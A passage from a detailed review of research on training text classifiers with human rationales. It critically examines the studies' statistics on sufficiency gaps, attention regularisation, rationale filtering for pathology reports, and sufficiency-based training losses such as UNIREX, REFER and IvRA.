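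Across all four models, 27 of the 56 ratios were above 1. Kamp and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each ratio by repeatedly resampling the three runs of each kind. Ten intervals were entirely above 1 and six were entirely below. They advise caution because three runs are so few. Even if regularisation had no effect, all three regularised runs would beat all three ordinary runs one time in 20, so about three of the 56 comparisons would look like successes by chance.

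#### Gains from random words

A gain after attention regularisation may depend little on which words the annotator marked. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* with a control that Kamp and colleagues did not use. They directed the models' attention to randomly chosen words, using the same number in each text as the annotator had marked and avoiding the marked words where possible. In sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and stance detection (deciding whether a text is for or against something), random words often improved BERT and DeBERTa about as much as human rationales did.

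Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss adds noise, which makes it harder for a classifier to memorise its training texts. They tested this by shuffling the labels, so that memorisation was the only way to reduce the loss on the training texts. Ordinary models soon began to memorise, but models trained with the attention loss did not, whether that loss targeted human rationales or random words.

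In Stacey and colleagues' experiment on e-SNLI, by contrast, shuffled attention targets slightly hurt performance. Their training set had about 550,000 sentence pairs, so memorisation may have been less of a problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues saw the largest improvements with only 100 or 200 training texts.

If a gain comes from noise, it does not depend on which words the rationales mark, so no measure of the rationales' quality could predict it.

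Human rationales did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in 75% of them, using exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They tested BERT on unaltered reviews. F1 was 0.55 with ordinary training, 0.57 with random words and 0.83 with human rationales, using a squared-error attention loss. DeBERTa was less affected by the shortcut, with an F1 of 0.88 after ordinary training. With an absolute-error loss, random words raised this to 0.93 and human rationales to 0.94.

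Arguments on unseen topics pose a similar problem, because a classifier can learn the vocabulary of its training topics instead of what makes a sentence an argument. BERT's 14% gain there is therefore more likely to depend on the marked words than the small gains elsewhere are.

The weight given to the attention loss can also cause differences in the gain. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best weight varied greatly between datasets and loss functions. Kamp and colleagues simply added the attention loss to the label loss, which may have suited some datasets better than others.

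### The correlation across datasets

To compare gaps with gains, Kamp and colleagues combined the 14 tasks into six data points, one per dataset, because versions of the same dataset are not independent. They also adjusted the gain for the room each classifier had to improve:

normalised gain = (F1 with rationales − ordinary F1) / (1 − ordinary F1)

For BERT on unseen topics, the normalised gain is (0.789 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.31. The adjustment can make a small gain look large. On subordinate clauses, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 0.967 and the gain ratio was 1.01, which gives a normalised gain of about 0.29, so a 1% improvement there counts almost as much as a 14% improvement on unseen topics.

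They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the datasets by gap with their order by gain. For six datasets, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 35

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It would be negative if smaller gaps went with larger gains.

| Model | Correlation when the context is deleted | Correlation when the context is masked |
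|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.49 | −0.54 |
| Pythia | 0.14 | −0.26 |

The correlation for BERT was in the expected direction, but its p-value was 0.33. If gaps and gains were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about a third of the time. The correlations for ModernBERT and GPT-Neo were weak or absent.

#### What six data points can show

With six datasets, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Only 24 of the 720 possible orderings give a correlation that strong. For smaller gaps to be significantly correlated with larger gains, the ranking from smallest to largest gap would have to match the ranking from largest to smallest gain, with at most two pairs of neighbours swapped.

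The uncertainty is easier to see as a confidence interval. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* gives an approximate formula for a correlation r based on n data points:

limits = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 × √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)))

For r = −0.49 and n = 6, the confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to 0.58. The data are therefore compatible with an almost perfect relationship in the expected direction, no relationship, or a moderate one in the opposite direction. A correlation of −0.49 would have been significant with 18 datasets. A study would need about 30 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

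Measurement errors also make the result harder to interpret. In the earlier hypothetical example, errors in both measures reduced a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.55. If the errors here were similar, −0.49 would be close to the strongest correlation to be expected.

BERT's correlation is weak evidence that a link exists. Most of its gain ratios are within 1% of 1.00, so another three runs could easily change the order of most datasets. A rank correlation gives these tiny differences the same weight as the large gain on arguments.

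Pythia's results show how fragile a correlation across six datasets is. The datasets ranked similarly by gap whether the context was deleted or masked, with a correlation between the two methods of 0.83 for Pythia and 0.94 for BERT. The average size of Pythia's gaps was 0.04 with either method. Yet switching from deletion to masking changed Pythia's correlation between gap and gain from slightly positive to slightly negative.

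Kamp and colleagues had expected the two methods to differ more for Pythia, because BERT saw mask tokens during pre-training and Pythia did not. They concluded that either method may be suitable for both kinds of model. However, both methods produce out-of-distribution inputs, so their agreement does not show that the scores are unaffected by such inputs.

Kamp and colleagues tested a simpler rule, that the tasks with negative average gaps would be the ones where regularisation helped. This rule also failed. With deletion, it held in 29% of tasks for BERT and 36% for Pythia.

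#### Finding the marked words

The gap also had almost no correlation with how well a model could find the rationale words (0.14 for BERT and −0.09 for Pythia). Word-finding ratios seem to depend largely on how much of the text annotators marked. The ratios ranged from 1.43 to 1.86 on AURC-8 and SST, where the rationales are long. On CoNLL-chunk they never exceeded 1.02, because labelling every word as unmarked already gave an F1 of at least 0.97.

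Finding the words well did not guarantee a training gain either. On arguments about unseen topics, ModernBERT had the highest word-finding ratio in the study, 1.86, but attention regularisation lowered its F1 by 3%. BERT's ratio there was only 1.57, yet its F1 rose by 14%.

Kamp and colleagues also measured the gap again after attention regularisation. If a model had learned to rely on the marked words, its prediction should change less when it is given only those words, and the gap should move towards zero. With deletion, the average size of the gap stayed at 0.10 for BERT and went from 0.04 to 0.05 for Pythia. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that regularisation can redirect attention without much changing which words the predictions depend on.

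### The correlation across individual texts

Comparing individual texts gives far more data points than comparing six datasets. For each model, Kamp and colleagues selected the tasks with the highest and lowest gain ratios and correlated each text's gap with whether the classifier labelled it correctly. They reasoned that if a small gap means an informative rationale, the classifier should label texts with small gaps correctly more often, so the correlation should be negative.

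The researchers expected negative correlations but did not find them. For BERT, the correlation was weakly to moderately positive on arguments about unseen topics, where rationales had helped, and weaker or absent on HateXplain. GPT-Neo showed some strong positive correlations, while Pythia and ModernBERT showed little or no correlation.

The contrast was clearer at the extremes. The next table shows the share of texts that the regularised classifier labelled correctly in the tenth with the largest gaps and in the tenth with the lowest, which includes the most negative gaps.

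| Model | Task | Largest gaps | Lowest gaps | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | AURC-8, unseen topics (highest gain) | 95% | 33% | 62 |
| BERT | HateXplain, all annotators (lowest gain) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| GPT-Neo | Subordinate clauses (highest gain) | 87% | 12% | 75 |
| GPT-Neo | Particles (lowest gain) | 84% | 46% | 38 |
| Pythia | HateXplain, any annotator (highest gain) | 81% | 72% | 9 |
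| Pythia | AURC-8, familiar topics (lowest gain) | 73% | 69% | 4 |
| ModernBERT | HateXplain, any annotator (highest gain) | 72% | 71% | 1 |
| ModernBERT | Adverb phrases (lowest gain) | 67% | 74% | −7 |

The paper by Kamp and colleagues is inconsistent about which figures belong to which model. The table above follows the main text, which assigns the differences of 75 and 38 points to GPT-Neo. A table in the appendix assigns those figures to Pythia, the main text's Pythia figures to ModernBERT, and its ModernBERT figures to GPT-Neo. The main text is probably right, because GPT-Neo also has the strong positive correlations. The BERT figures are the same in both.

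These predictions are for test texts, whose rationales were not used in training, so the comparison cannot show whether training on rationales with small gaps is more useful than training on rationales with large ones.

### Contextual impact as an interpretation

Kamp and colleagues concluded that the gap describes how the rationale relates to its context, rather than how informative the rationale is on its own, so they renamed it "contextual impact". In their account, a text with a large positive gap has evidence in both the rationale and the context, and the context interferes little with the rationale. When the gap is strongly negative, the context pulls the classifier away from the correct label. Classifiers would then do better on texts with large positive gaps, as BERT and GPT-Neo did.

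The name fits because the two inputs differ only in whether the context is present. This also helps explain why an informative rationale can get a poor score. If a classifier recognises negative reviews by the studio's name, it may lose confidence when it sees only "extraordinarily horrendous". The large gap then comes from the classifier's shortcut rather than from a poor choice by the annotator. Kamp and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts in the context.

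But the context can contain evidence even when contextual impact is low. The gap measures what the context adds once the rationale is present, so it was zero for the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, although the context contained the unmarked attack. Comprehensiveness would reveal the duplicate evidence, and Kamp and colleagues suggest studying that metric next.

### The arithmetic link between gap and correctness

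The pattern across individual texts supports this interpretation less than it seems to, because the gap is calculated partly from the full-text prediction. If the gap uses the true class, then even with random words as rationales, the full-text prediction must be correct when the gap is above 0.50 and, with two classes, wrong when it is below −0.50.

The argument depends on which class Kamp and colleagues used. Their formula refers only to "a given class", and they cite DeYoung and colleagues, who used the predicted class. But the caption to their SST example specifies the correct label. They also report gaps below −0.50 for BERT on arguments about unseen topics, a two-class task. Those gaps would be impossible with the predicted class, because its full-text probability would always be at least 0.50.

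For the same task, Kamp and colleagues describe "a clear threshold", with all predictions wrong below −0.50 and correct above 0.50. They discuss this as a result of learning from rationales, without mentioning that it follows from the subtraction. The ordinary classifier, which was trained without rationales, had the same threshold.

#### Smaller gaps

The link is not limited to gaps beyond 0.50. Medical researchers know the problem as mathematical coupling, which arises when they compare a patient's initial score with the change in that score. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the two are usually correlated even when the treatment does nothing. A researcher might wrongly conclude, for example, that a drug works best for patients with high initial blood pressure.

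Their formula also applies to the sufficiency gap. If the full-text and rationale probabilities vary equally and have a correlation of r, then:

correlation between the gap and the full-text probability = √((1 − r) / 2)

| Correlation between the two probabilities (r) | Correlation between the gap and the full-text probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

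*Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes the case in the top row as a common demonstration of the problem, though the paper's sign is reversed because it subtracts in the opposite order.

The gap will tend to correlate with correctness because both depend on the full-text probability. If the two probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1 in a two-class task, the gap would have a correlation of 0.61 with correctness. Every prediction would be correct in the tenth of texts with the highest gaps and wrong in the tenth with the lowest. Real classifiers are much less random, but the example shows that a large contrast between the extremes is not necessarily evidence about the rationales.

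#### Texts with nothing to mark

The link is even tighter when a rationale is empty, which happens in 12 of the 14 tasks. A sentence without an argument, phrase or name of the relevant type has nothing to mark, and HateXplain's annotators marked words only in posts they considered hateful or offensive. Kamp and colleagues averaged the gap over all the texts in each dataset, including those with empty rationales. Deleting the context from such a text leaves nothing, and a given classifier assigns the same probabilities to every empty text. For all texts of this kind in a task, the gap is therefore the full-text probability minus a constant, so a larger gap only means that the classifier was more confident in the correct label.

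This may help explain the strong correlations for GPT-Neo. Both of its selected tasks have very few marked words, so most of their sentences probably have empty rationales. Sentences that do have a rationale could produce the lowest gaps. For example, a classifier might miss the particle "up" in a long sentence but detect it on its own. It would then give the true class a low probability on the full text and a high one on the rationale, resulting in a strongly negative gap and a wrong prediction.

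#### What the arithmetic leaves unexplained

The word-finding results are a useful comparison because the gap is not calculated from a model's success at finding marked words. For BERT and Pythia, this success had no correlation with the gap on individual texts, as one would expect if the correlations with correct labels came largely from the subtraction.

Arithmetic cannot explain all the results, though. If the rationale probabilities closely follow the full-text probabilities but vary much more, the expected correlation can disappear or become negative. ModernBERT did slightly worse on the adverb-phrase texts with the largest gaps than on those with the smallest. In addition, the percentages in the table come from regularised classifiers, whereas the gaps appear to come from ordinary ones. If so, the arithmetic affects the percentages only to the extent that the two classifiers make the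 same predictions.

In tasks where regularisation raised F1, it improved predictions mainly on texts with large gaps, except with ModernBERT. This is difficult to explain by arithmetic, because an ordinary classifier already tends to be right on those texts, which leaves less room for improvement. The result fits the idea that a classifier may have little left to learn from a rationale with a good sufficiency score. However, the evidence comes from only three tasks, which Kamp and colleagues selected because regularisation had worked well on them.

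A better test would compare texts that the ordinary classifier gave the same full-text probability. If the gap still predicted which of those texts the regularised classifier labelled correctly, the subtraction could not explain the relationship. Clifton and Clifton recommend a similar adjustment for initial scores in medical trials.

### Merged and agreed annotations

HateXplain allows a more controlled comparison because it has two sets of rationales for the same posts. The merged set contains every word that at least one annotator marked, and the agreed set contains only the words that all of them marked. Kamp and colleagues found that merged rationales had smaller gaps for all four models and mostly higher gain ratios. They took this as cautious support for a link between sufficiency and gains, and as a reason to keep words on which annotators disagree.

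Merged rationales have smaller gaps because they contain all the agreed words and usually some others, so they leave out less of the original post.

The higher gain ratios are also doubtful because the ordinary ModernBERT and Pythia classifiers scored differently on the two versions. Their scores should have been about the same, since both versions have the same posts and labels and ordinary training does not use rationales.

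| Model | Merged: ordinary F1 | Merged: with rationales | Agreed: ordinary F1 | Agreed: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.660 | 0.67 | 0.673 | 0.67 |
| Pythia | 0.582 | 0.62 | 0.621 | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 0.499 | 0.61 | 0.547 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 | 0.55 | 0.541 | 0.55 |

Merged rationales have higher gain ratios for ModernBERT and Pythia because the ordinary classifiers they were compared with were weaker. The final scores were slightly higher with agreed rationales for these two models and about equal for the other two. Using the average of ModernBERT's two ordinary classifier scores, 0.523, as the baseline for both gives gain ratios of about 1.16 for merged rationales and 1.19 for agreed ones, which reverses the order.

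ModernBERT's two ordinary scores differ by almost 10%, although neither used rationales. Only three of the 56 gain ratios in the study represent a larger improvement than that. A fair comparison of the two versions would use the same ordinary classifiers for both and many more than three runs.

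## Experiments that filter or optimise rationales by sufficiency

The correlation study covered only six datasets, too few to settle whether sufficiency and training gains are linked. Other experiments use sufficiency scores in training and measure whether accuracy improves. Some discard rationales with poor scores before training, while others train models so that their rationales score well. Discarding rationales has not reliably made classifiers more accurate. Training for sufficiency has improved the scores considerably, but accuracy has usually stayed about the same or fallen slightly.

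### Filtering pathology rationales by score

Metzner and colleagues ran the largest filtering experiment, using their classifier for 69 cancer sites. They started with 87,252 pathology reports and added 96,679 specialist rationales as extra training samples. They then repeated the training with only the rationales whose bounded sufficiency was above 0.2, and again with only those above 0.817. As a control, they added 96,679 new labelled reports instead of rationales.

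The base model was Clinical Longformer, a transformer pre-trained on medical text that can process 4,096 tokens at once. The second model added a mechanism that attends to phrases as well as single words. The table shows macro-F1 on 22,012 test reports.

| Added to the original reports | Samples added | Base model | Phrase-attention model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| All rationales | 96,679 | 0.571 | 0.617 |
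| Rationales scoring above 0.2 | 94,176 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Rationales scoring above 0.817 | 80,950 | 0.580 | 0.610 |
| New reports | 96,679 | 0.611 | 0.625 |

The 0.2 threshold gave the best result with rationales for both models, but it removed only 2,503 of them, which is less than 3%. For the base model, adding all the rationales raised macro-F1 by 0.004, and leaving out these 2,503 raised it by another 0.015. That second gain could be a real effect only if the removed rationales were remarkably harmful. For the phrase-attention model, leaving out the same rationales changed macro-F1 by only 0.003.

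The stricter of the two filters removed 16% of the rationales. Compared with using all the rationales, this helped the base model and hurt the phrase-attention model. Accuracy barely changed with either filter, staying between 0.888 and 0.890 for the base model and at 0.904 for the phrase-attention model.

Metzner and colleagues mark the base model's 0.586 as a significant improvement over training on reports alone. However, their confidence intervals for macro-F1 are probably too narrow. The published figures match this formula:

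margin = 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / 22,012)

The formula is suitable for accuracy but not for macro-F1, because eight of the sites have fewer than ten test reports. If a site has three test reports and the model gets all of them wrong, its F1 is 0. One correct prediction, with no false positives, would raise the site's F1 to 0.5 and macro-F1 by 0.5/69, or about 0.007. That is more than the published margin, and two such predictions would account for the filter's whole benefit. The intervals also omit variation between training runs.

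The researchers tried several thresholds and reported 0.2 because it gave the largest improvement, so some of that improvement is probably luck. They chose the 0.817 threshold to exclude about 88% of the rationales that had led to wrong predictions in preliminary experiments.

#### Equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered rationales

A good control would remove the same number of rationales at random. Metzner and colleagues did not run this control on the full set, but their smaller experiments are similar. They added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites, drawn at random from either the full set or a filtered one. The number of rationales is therefore almost equal in the two conditions (only 973 kidney rationales scored above 0.817). The table shows macro-F1 over all the sites.

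| Model | Rationales per site | Drawn from all | Drawn from those above 0.2 | Drawn from those above 0.817 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0.567 without rationales) | 100 | 0.555 | 0.565 | 0.564 |
| Base | 500 | 0.568 | 0.563 | 0.565 |
| Base | 1,000 | 0.570 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| Phrase-attention (0.597 without rationales) | 100 | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.584 |
| Phrase-attention | 500 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.580 |
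| Phrase-attention | 1,000 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Filtered rationales did better than unfiltered ones in four of the twelve comparisons, worse in seven and equally well in one. The results for the ten individual sites are also mixed. With the stricter threshold, filtering raised F1 in 30 of 60 comparisons, lowered it in 26 and left it unchanged in four.

Thyroid cancer had the most erratic results. Trained on reports alone, the base model had an F1 of 0 for thyroid cancer, despite 1,500 training reports. It scored 0.789 for stomach cancer, which had a similar number of reports. Adding 100 unfiltered rationales per site raised the thyroid score to 0.226, but adding 1,000 raised it to only 0.089. When the added rationales were limited to those with sufficiency above 0.2, the score was higher with 1,000 rationales (0.217) than with 100 (0.048).

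The filter can hardly explain these differences. Only 4% of thyroid rationales scored 0.2 or less, so a random hundred from the full set would contain about four that the filter excludes. The difference between 0.226 and 0.048 is much more likely due to chance in sampling and training. The phrase-attention model's thyroid score was just as erratic, at 0.307 without rationales, 0.180 with 100 per site, 0.313 with 500 and 0.152 with 1,000.

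Metzner and colleagues conclude that sufficiency alone is not an ideal way to select rationales. Filtering gave no reliable benefit in their experiments, but the results are too noisy to rule out a small one.

#### How the scores were produced

The scores may have been poorly suited to filtering. The probabilities used to calculate them may have come from separately trained models. Metzner and colleagues also trained both classifiers on filtered sets of exactly the same size, which suggests that they used one set of scores for both, although sufficiency depends heavily on the classifier.

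The rationales came from reports whose labels the scoring model had probably seen in training. The base model's accuracy was 0.932 on its training reports and 0.885 on the test set, so some of its confidence on the training reports came from memorisation. A team could avoid this by splitting its reports into several parts and scoring each with a model trained on the others.

A rationale that corrects a wrong prediction gets a low bounded sufficiency, so the filter may also have discarded rationales that would have helped. Rationales of this kind could make up much of what the 0.2 filter removed, because the base model misclassified about 5,900 of its training reports, more than twice the number of rationales removed.

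The filter's stricter threshold removed 5% of the rationales for breast cancer, the most common site, but 30% of those for pancreatic cancer. Scores were generally higher for sites with more training reports. Metzner and colleagues think this is because the classifier is more confident about common cancers, not because the rationales for those cancers are better. A single threshold for all sites therefore tends to remove rationales from sites that already have few training examples, which can lower macro-F1.

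#### Why new reports helped more

New reports raised macro-F1 more than any set of rationales did, by 0.044 for the base model and 0.028 for the phrase-attention model. Metzner and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the goal.

The sampling may have exaggerated the advantage of new reports over rationales. Specialists wrote rationales only when they disagreed with the software's first choice, so the original training reports were unusual cases. About 83% of them came from New Jersey, compared with 49% of the test reports. The rationales came from these original reports, so they could not correct the mismatch. The new reports were selected at random, matched to the rationales by cancer site, and so may have resembled the test set more closely. A team whose training texts already resemble its test texts might gain less from adding more texts.

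The comparison also covers only one way of using rationales. In preliminary tests with the base model, macro-F1 was 0.547 with reports alone, 0.562 with rationales as extra samples and 0.525 with word-level labels. A version that used rationales to control two attention heads scored 0.573, but it also had an extra attention layer. Filtering could affect that method differently.

### Ignoring rationales that lead to the wrong label

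Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried a more direct form of selection as part of their work on extract-then-predict models. Their method, selective supervision, ignores a human rationale if the model cannot predict the true label from it:

total loss = label loss + c × λ × average word loss

Here c is 1 if the predictor gives the right label from the human rationale alone, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the marked sentences for a MultiRC question lead the predictor to the wrong answer, c is 0 and the extractor does not learn to select them, but the model still learns from the passage and its label. The model repeats the check in every training batch, so it may skip a rationale early in training and use it later.

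This rule seems better than bounded sufficiency for choosing training material, because it keeps a rationale that corrects a mistake and drops one that repeats it.

The experiment was also better controlled than a comparison of two models. The researchers switched on selective supervision in half of the 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER, and in half of the 36 for e-SNLI, then used regression to estimate its effect while allowing for the other settings. The last two columns of the table show F1 for finding the marked words, counting only texts where the human rationale leads to the right label.

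| Dataset | Estimated effect on accuracy (points) | Best accuracy without selection | Best accuracy with selection | Word-finding F1 without selection | Word-finding F1 with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | +0.4 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 59.3 | 56.2 |
| FEVER | −0.6 | 91.5% | 90.6% | 79.0 | 61.2 |
| e-SNLI | −3.2 | 90.1% | 88.8% | 61.2 | 49.0 |

The effect was not statistically significant for MultiRC, but it was significant and harmful for the other two datasets. The models became worse at finding the useful rationales on all three datasets, although the method was meant to make them better at it.

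Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that selection left the extractor with too little training data, but this does not fit the differences between the datasets very well. Judging by ordinary BERT, selection would remove about 26% of the rationales in MultiRC and e-SNLI and 11% of those in FEVER. These shares are rough, because the predictor changes during training. Selection should have done the most harm on MultiRC, which has only about 32,000 examples, but that was the only dataset where it did no clear harm. It did clear harm on e-SNLI, even though more than 400,000 rationales would remain there.

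Which rationales are kept may matter more than how many. If the predictor recognises one class more easily from fragments, the extractor will learn mostly from rationales for that class. Selection may also remove the evidence the model most needs to learn. In the e-SNLI pair with "sits" and "laying", for example, the classifier had not learned that the verbs conflict, so the rule would exclude the rationale. Removing the same number of rationales at random would have shown whether quantity or selection was responsible.

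The failure is notable because sufficiency-accuracy had correctly predicted which of these datasets would gain most. The average over a dataset may indicate how much the marked words can support the task, even if a failure on one text is better evidence about the classifier than about the text's rationale.

### Training models to give sufficient rationales

Other researchers have made sufficiency part of the training objective. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier together with an extractor that ranks the words of each text and selects the top few per cent. Unlike an extract-then-predict model, the classifier still receives the full text when it makes its prediction. The loss has four parts:

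total loss = label loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × word loss

The word loss trains the extractor to match human rationales. The sufficiency loss compares the label loss on the selected words with the label loss on the full text:

sufficiency loss = max(−m, loss on rationale − loss on full text) + m

The margin m is a constant that keeps the result from becoming negative. Suppose m is 0.1 and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.70 on the rationale. The label losses are 0.11 and 0.36, so the sufficiency loss is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. If training raises the probability on the rationale to 0.95, the sufficiency loss falls to about 0.05.

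The comprehensiveness loss works the other way, by making the classifier less able to predict the label from the context. Chan and colleagues found that a weight of 0.5 for each of these two losses usually worked best. With those weights, and as long as neither loss has reached its limit, the classifier in effect minimises:

loss on full text + 0.5 × loss on rationale − 0.5 × loss on context

The middle term is much like adding rationales to the training set as extra samples. This trains the classifier on short fragments, which can narrow the sufficiency gap even if the classifier handles full texts no better than before.

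#### What a rise in accuracy would show

If a method like this narrowed the sufficiency gap and raised accuracy, it would show that sufficiency and accuracy can improve together, but not that sufficiency predicts the gain from training. The system selects the rationales itself, and the score comes from the model after that training. By contrast, a team deciding whether to pay for human rationales has only a score from an ordinary classifier.

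Accuracy could also rise for a reason unrelated to sufficiency. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that directing attention to random words often helped, perhaps by making memorisation harder, and a sufficiency loss might have a similar effect. To test whether sufficiency predicts gains in accuracy, researchers would need to train otherwise identical classifiers on several sets of rationales with different initial sufficiency scores, then compare the gains. For the same reasons, a method that improves sufficiency without raising accuracy is only indirect evidence against a predictive link.

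#### Better sufficiency, lower task scores

One version of UNIREX uses separate networks for the classifier and the extractor. The word loss affects only the extractor, so when it is the only additional loss, the classifier is trained in the ordinary way. The table compares this setup with one that adds the comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses, to show how they affect the classifier. Results are averaged over three runs. Task scores are accuracy for SST and CoS-E (multiple-choice common-sense questions) and macro-F1 for the other datasets.

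| Dataset | Gap without the two losses | Gap with them | Task score without them | Task score with them | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.255 | 0.167 | 94.86 | 93.81 | −1.05 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.238 | 0.216 | 95.83 | 94.33 | −1.50 |
| CoS-E | 0.390 | 0.321 | 64.13 | 62.50 | −1.63 |
| MultiRC | 0.322 | 0.165 | 69.91 | 67.53 | −2.38 |
| e-SNLI | 0.371 | 0.346 | 90.80 | 90.51 | −0.29 |

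The gap narrowed and the task score fell on all five datasets. Some of the falls in score could be due to chance. On SST, another group of ordinary classifiers in the same study averaged 93.81, and using that group as the baseline would remove the difference. The fall on MultiRC is more convincing because it is about three times its standard error.

Chan and colleagues report that their best version outperformed the strongest alternatives by 32.9% on average. That figure combines faithfulness, agreement with human rationales and task performance, so it does not show that the classifier became more accurate.

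Both losses changed at once, so these results do not isolate sufficiency. An ablation on SST comes closer to isolating it. The ablation used a version in which the classifier and extractor share most of one network, and all three models also used the word loss.

| Losses used | Sufficiency gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.310 | 93.59 ± 0.11 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.152 | 94.16 ± 0.39 |
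| Both | 0.113 | 93.68 ± 0.67 |

Adding the sufficiency loss to the comprehensiveness loss cut the gap by almost two thirds and raised accuracy by 0.09 points, far less than the variation between runs. The model with only the sufficiency loss had the highest accuracy, but the ablation did not include a model with neither loss for comparison.

Saliency-guided training, an earlier method that Chan and colleagues used for comparison, gave the most favourable results. It adds a loss based on sufficiency, but none based on comprehensiveness or human rationales. Its sufficiency gaps were smaller on all five datasets than those of ordinary classifiers explained by integrated gradients. The task score rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points on SST, Movie Reviews and CoS-E, but fell by 0.1 on MultiRC and 0.6 on e-SNLI. The rises are too small to be reliable with three runs each, though they suggest that better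 sufficiency need not reduce accuracy.

A classifier can have perfect sufficiency and still perform poorly. FRESH, another method in the comparison, trains a predictor that receives only selected words. Its sufficiency gap is always zero because the predictor never uses the rest of the text. On SST, its accuracy was 78.8%, about 15 points below an ordinary classifier's.

Results on new kinds of text were similar. Chan and colleagues trained classifiers on SST and tested them on Amazon reviews. Ordinary training gave a gap of 0.224 and an accuracy of 91.1%, while the version with separate networks had a gap of 0.098 and an accuracy of 89.4%. A third version, which selected words by integrated gradients, had the smallest gap, 0.073, but its accuracy averaged only 77.9% and varied widely between runs. The researchers note that faithfulness did not seem strongly related to task performance.

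#### Training the extractor for sufficiency

When UNIREX uses separate networks for the extractor and classifier, the sufficiency loss trains only the classifier, because each word is either selected or not and gradients cannot pass through that selection. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) kept the same kinds of losses but estimated how changes in the word scores would change the selection, so the extractor could learn which words are sufficient for a prediction.

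They trained models on e-SNLI with and without the additional losses, then tested them on e-SNLI and on other sentence pairs.

| Test set | Gap without the losses | Gap with them | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.205 | 0.059 | 90.47% | 90.33% |
| MNLI | 0.206 | 0.109 | 74.65% | 74.10% |
| HANS | 0.305 | 0.071 | 67.09% | 66.06% |
| MNLI pairs reworded to change the label | 0.226 | 0.091 | 82.66% | 82.11% |
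| MNLI pairs reworded to keep the label | 0.201 | 0.050 | 88.72% | 88.37% |

The gap shrank by almost half on MNLI and by more elsewhere, but accuracy fell slightly on every test set in the table. On 50 further MNLI pairs that the researchers annotated by hand, accuracy rose from 76% to 78%, a difference of one correct answer. The model trained with the losses had a smaller gap on texts it classified correctly (0.049) than on those it got wrong (0.157). Small gaps can therefore be associated with correct predictions even when training to reduce the gap does not improve accuracy.

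The design does not isolate sufficiency, because the losses for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement with human rationales were all added together. CoS-E allows a partial separation:

| Losses added | Sufficiency gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rationales | 0.210 | 61.35% |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | 0.000 | 63.21% |
| All three | 0.149 | 64.23% |

Adding the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses to the loss for human rationales narrowed the gap and raised accuracy by almost 3 points. This is the clearest case of the gap and accuracy improving together. But the model with a gap of zero was not the most accurate, and Chan and colleagues obtained 63.56% with ordinary training. Their scores on CoS-E had standard deviations of up to about 2 points, so much of the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

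#### Training attention for sufficiency alone

*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) trained a model's attention weights to serve as its explanation. It used a sufficiency loss similar to the one in UNIREX, but trained a separate model for each criterion, which separates sufficiency from comprehensiveness and from agreement with human rationales. The next table shows sufficiency gaps for ELECTRA, a transformer, on film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (SNLI) and questions about passages (SQuAD).

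| Explanation | IMDb | SNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention over all layers | 0.157 | 0.514 | 0.620 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.130 | 0.679 | 0.728 |
| IvRA with softmax | 0.132 | 0.364 | 0.589 |
| IvRA with sparsemax | 0.040 | 0.220 | 0.459 |

Softmax and sparsemax both turn scores into weights that add up to 1, but only sparsemax can give a word zero weight. With softmax, the gap on IMDb was no better than that of last-layer attention, so much of the improvement depends on using sparsemax as well as on the sufficiency loss. IvRA also learns how to combine attention heads and layers, so comparing it with ordinary attention does not isolate the effect of the loss.

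#### Changing the words instead of the loss

Another ablation by Chan and colleagues comes closer to testing whether more sufficient rationales make better training material. They trained classifiers on SST with the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses but varied which words counted as the rationale.

| Words used as the rationale | Sufficiency gap after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
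| Random words | 0.327 | 94.05 ± 0.35 |
| Human rationales | 0.249 | 93.81 ± 0.54 |
| Words outside the human rationales | 0.357 | 93.47 ± 1.81 |
| Words chosen by integrated gradients | 0.171 | 92.97 ± 0.44 |

The words with the smallest gap produced the lowest accuracy, and human rationales did no better than random words. The differences are small, and ordinary classifiers already reached about 94% on SST, which left little room for rationales to help. The gaps were also measured on the trained classifiers, so we can't tell from them how the words would have scored before training.

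## Measuring usefulness by training a student model

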